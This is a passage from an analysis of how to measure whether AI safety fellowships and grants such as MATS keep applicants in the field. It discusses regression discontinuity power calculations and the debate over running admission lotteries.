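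These figures assume that people near the line are interchangeable. A full regression discontinuity also has to estimate how retention rises with the score, so it needs more people. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) checked 64 analyses in political science and found that only 22% had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. An effect of that size is roughly the difference between 60% and 70% retention.

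The total number of applicants can also be misleading. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022) argues that what matters is how densely applicants cluster around the cutoff. A fund with 900 applications, most of them obvious rejections, may have a smaller usable sample than one with 300 close calls. If looking up everyone would cost too much, *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) points to methods for calculating in advance how many people to follow up. It also recommends reporting the smallest effect a study could have detected, because power calculations based on the effect it found are often unreliable.

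Funders should be able to afford follow-up surveys. One commenter on the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. Paying that to all 706 people in a study comparing rates of 60% and 70% would cost $35,300, about the same as the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022–23.

### When near misses join another programme

The calculation gets worse if applicants who narrowly missed a grant get equivalent support elsewhere. Suppose support raises retention from 60% to 70% and other programmes work as well as the one under study.

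| Near misses who join another programme | Their retention | Gap from winners | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10 points | about 353 |
| A quarter | 62.5% | 7.5 points | about 620 |
| Half | 65% | 5 points | about 1,370 |
| Three-quarters | 67.5% | 2.5 points | about 5,390 |

The smaller gap still helps a funder decide whether to add places, because an applicant with other options gains less from another offer.

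A researcher who wants the effect of support itself can divide the gap by the difference in how many people got any:

effect of support = gap in retention ÷ (share of winners supported − share of near misses supported)

In the third row this gives 5 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 10 points. The division doubles the margin of error too, so it doesn't recover the lost precision. The result also holds only if losing affected people solely through the support they missed, which would not be true if rejection itself discouraged them.

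Excluding applicants who narrowly missed out but found a place elsewhere, as Stavropoulou and Viney did in their study of medical researchers, would only replace this problem with a bias in the programme's favour.

Applicants who were narrowly rejected can also get into the same programme later. MATS did not ask returning applicants how far they had got before, but its overview of the selection data describes personal codes that link an applicant's records. If those codes work across cohorts, MATS could use them to identify returning applicants who had narrowly missed out.

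### One programme or many?

A single programme could measure how often its scorers disagree, where the applicants it narrowly rejected go, and how long they take to find work. It could also detect or rule out a very large effect on retention.

MATS could run a well-powered experiment on rejection letters. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* notes that many organisations send near misses the same letter as other rejected applicants. MATS rejected about 2,000 applicants to its tenth cohort without offering them a place on the waiting list. If it randomly chose 1,000 such applicants to receive a more informative letter, and 20% of the others applied again, it could detect an increase of about 5 percentage points in the reapplication rate. This would test whether better letters reduce discouragement, but not whether a stipend changes careers.

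About six rounds the size of MATS's tenth would be enough to detect a 10-point effect on retention, if nobody on the waiting lists joined another programme. Thomas-Walters lists cohorts of 12 to 16 at LASR Labs and 30 at ARENA, a training programme in machine learning engineering. Even if every participant counted as a narrow win, ARENA would need about 12 rounds to reach the required 353 people, and LASR Labs would need at least 23. A fund that entered ten people in a draw every month and paid five would need almost six years to fund that many.

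Programmes could get an answer sooner by pooling their records, provided that they agreed on what counts as staying and when to check. Analysts would compare winners with near misses within each programme and round, then average the differences in retention. Comparing all winners with all near misses at once could make support look effective when it had changed nothing, because a selective programme with high retention might supply many of the winners.

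Pooled records would also show when someone narrowly rejected by one programme was a fellow at another. A single programme can learn this only by searching for people one at a time. Kairos, an organisation that runs AI safety talent programmes, is building a database that would let programmes share information about applicants who consent. But pooling yields an average across programmes, which could mask a weak programme among strong ones. A stipend without a mentor might also have quite a different effect from a fellowship, so small grants should be analysed separately if there are enough of them.

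### The argument over randomising

The audit started a long argument about whether any of this was worth doing. One commenter, who judged the programmes by the standards of global health research, wanted MATS to choose at random among its best applicants for a single round and follow everyone for three to five years. Kidd replied that MATS could not do this because mentors, who volunteer their time, choose the fellows, and the best mentors will work only with the strongest applicants. MATS cannot make a mentor take someone, and it considers mentors its main clients.

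This objection is a serious obstacle to running a lottery at a fellowship. A mentor who couldn't choose between two people might accept a coin toss, but the programme would need many such mentors. The objection doesn't apply to a stipend for independent research, since nobody has to supervise the winner. It also doesn't apply to a study of past decisions, which, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, wouldn't change who was selected or make any cohort worse.

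Kidd also argued that there may be only a few years before AI matches human abilities across the board, so even slightly worse choices could waste important mentors' time. A draw would make the choices worse on average only to the extent that reviewers can tell which applicants in it are stronger. MATS found that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings, which suggests that the loss would be small near the cutoff, although mentors also see interviews and work tests.

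The time a trial takes is a bigger problem. Kidd said that the programme's most important results, such as new organisations, leading roles and influential research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after it ends. A lottery that began in early 2027 would have its first 18-month results in mid-2028, and a single fund would need years more to get enough entrants. Someone who expects transformative AI by then could reasonably decide not to run a trial. But people who applied in 2023 and 2024 have already passed the 18-month mark, so funders could look them up without waiting.

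Kidd describes MATS as a way to speed people up, an effect that is easier to measure than retention. Another participant noted that researchers could compare how many months winners and near misses took to reach their first role. If those times have a standard deviation of 8 months and the programme saves 3 months (invented figures), about 112 people per group would be enough to detect the difference, compared with the 353 needed for retention. The analysis must include people who never found a role, recording only that they had waited at least until the study ended, because leaving them out would make a programme look fast if its unsuccessful participants gave up looking.

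The commenter who wanted a trial distrusted studies of past records because a programme could run one privately and publish it only if the results were favourable. Others suggested registering the definitions and analysis in advance, and having people classify applicants' careers without knowing who was accepted. Registration stops a programme from redefining "AI safety role" after seeing the results. It doesn't force a programme to publish, but if an announced study never appears, people may ask why.

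Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants to ML4Good and similar programmes raised a different objection. In their experience, the top three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and people admitted near the bottom almost never turn out to be among the best. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would therefore miss the programme's effect on the people likely to have the most impact. They added that ML4Good sometimes admits everyone above an absolute standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. A regression discontinuity would still work in that case, because it can use any threshold as long as nobody moves applicants across it.

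Another commenter, who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had a similar concern: one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of its impact. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the admissions cutoff. That is plausible but unproven, and a fellowship that brought one exceptional researcher into the field a year early might justify its whole budget. Thomas-Walters accepted that studying applicants near the cutoff is more useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the programme should exist.

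Some evidence suggests that funders can't identify exceptional people in advance. The audit cites a senior researcher who reviewed early impressions of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is typical, some future exceptional researchers are near the funding cutoff, and a study of applicants there would include them.

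Comparing two groups of 63 still couldn't measure the grants' value well. If one person in 60 produces half of the impact, each group would contain about one such person, and both could easily end up in the same group by chance. A small lottery would have the same problem. The 2023 hold also excluded the highest-rated grants by design. Only a lottery among all applicants above the funding bar would include the strongest ones, and a funder would have to leave some of its favourites unfunded to run it.
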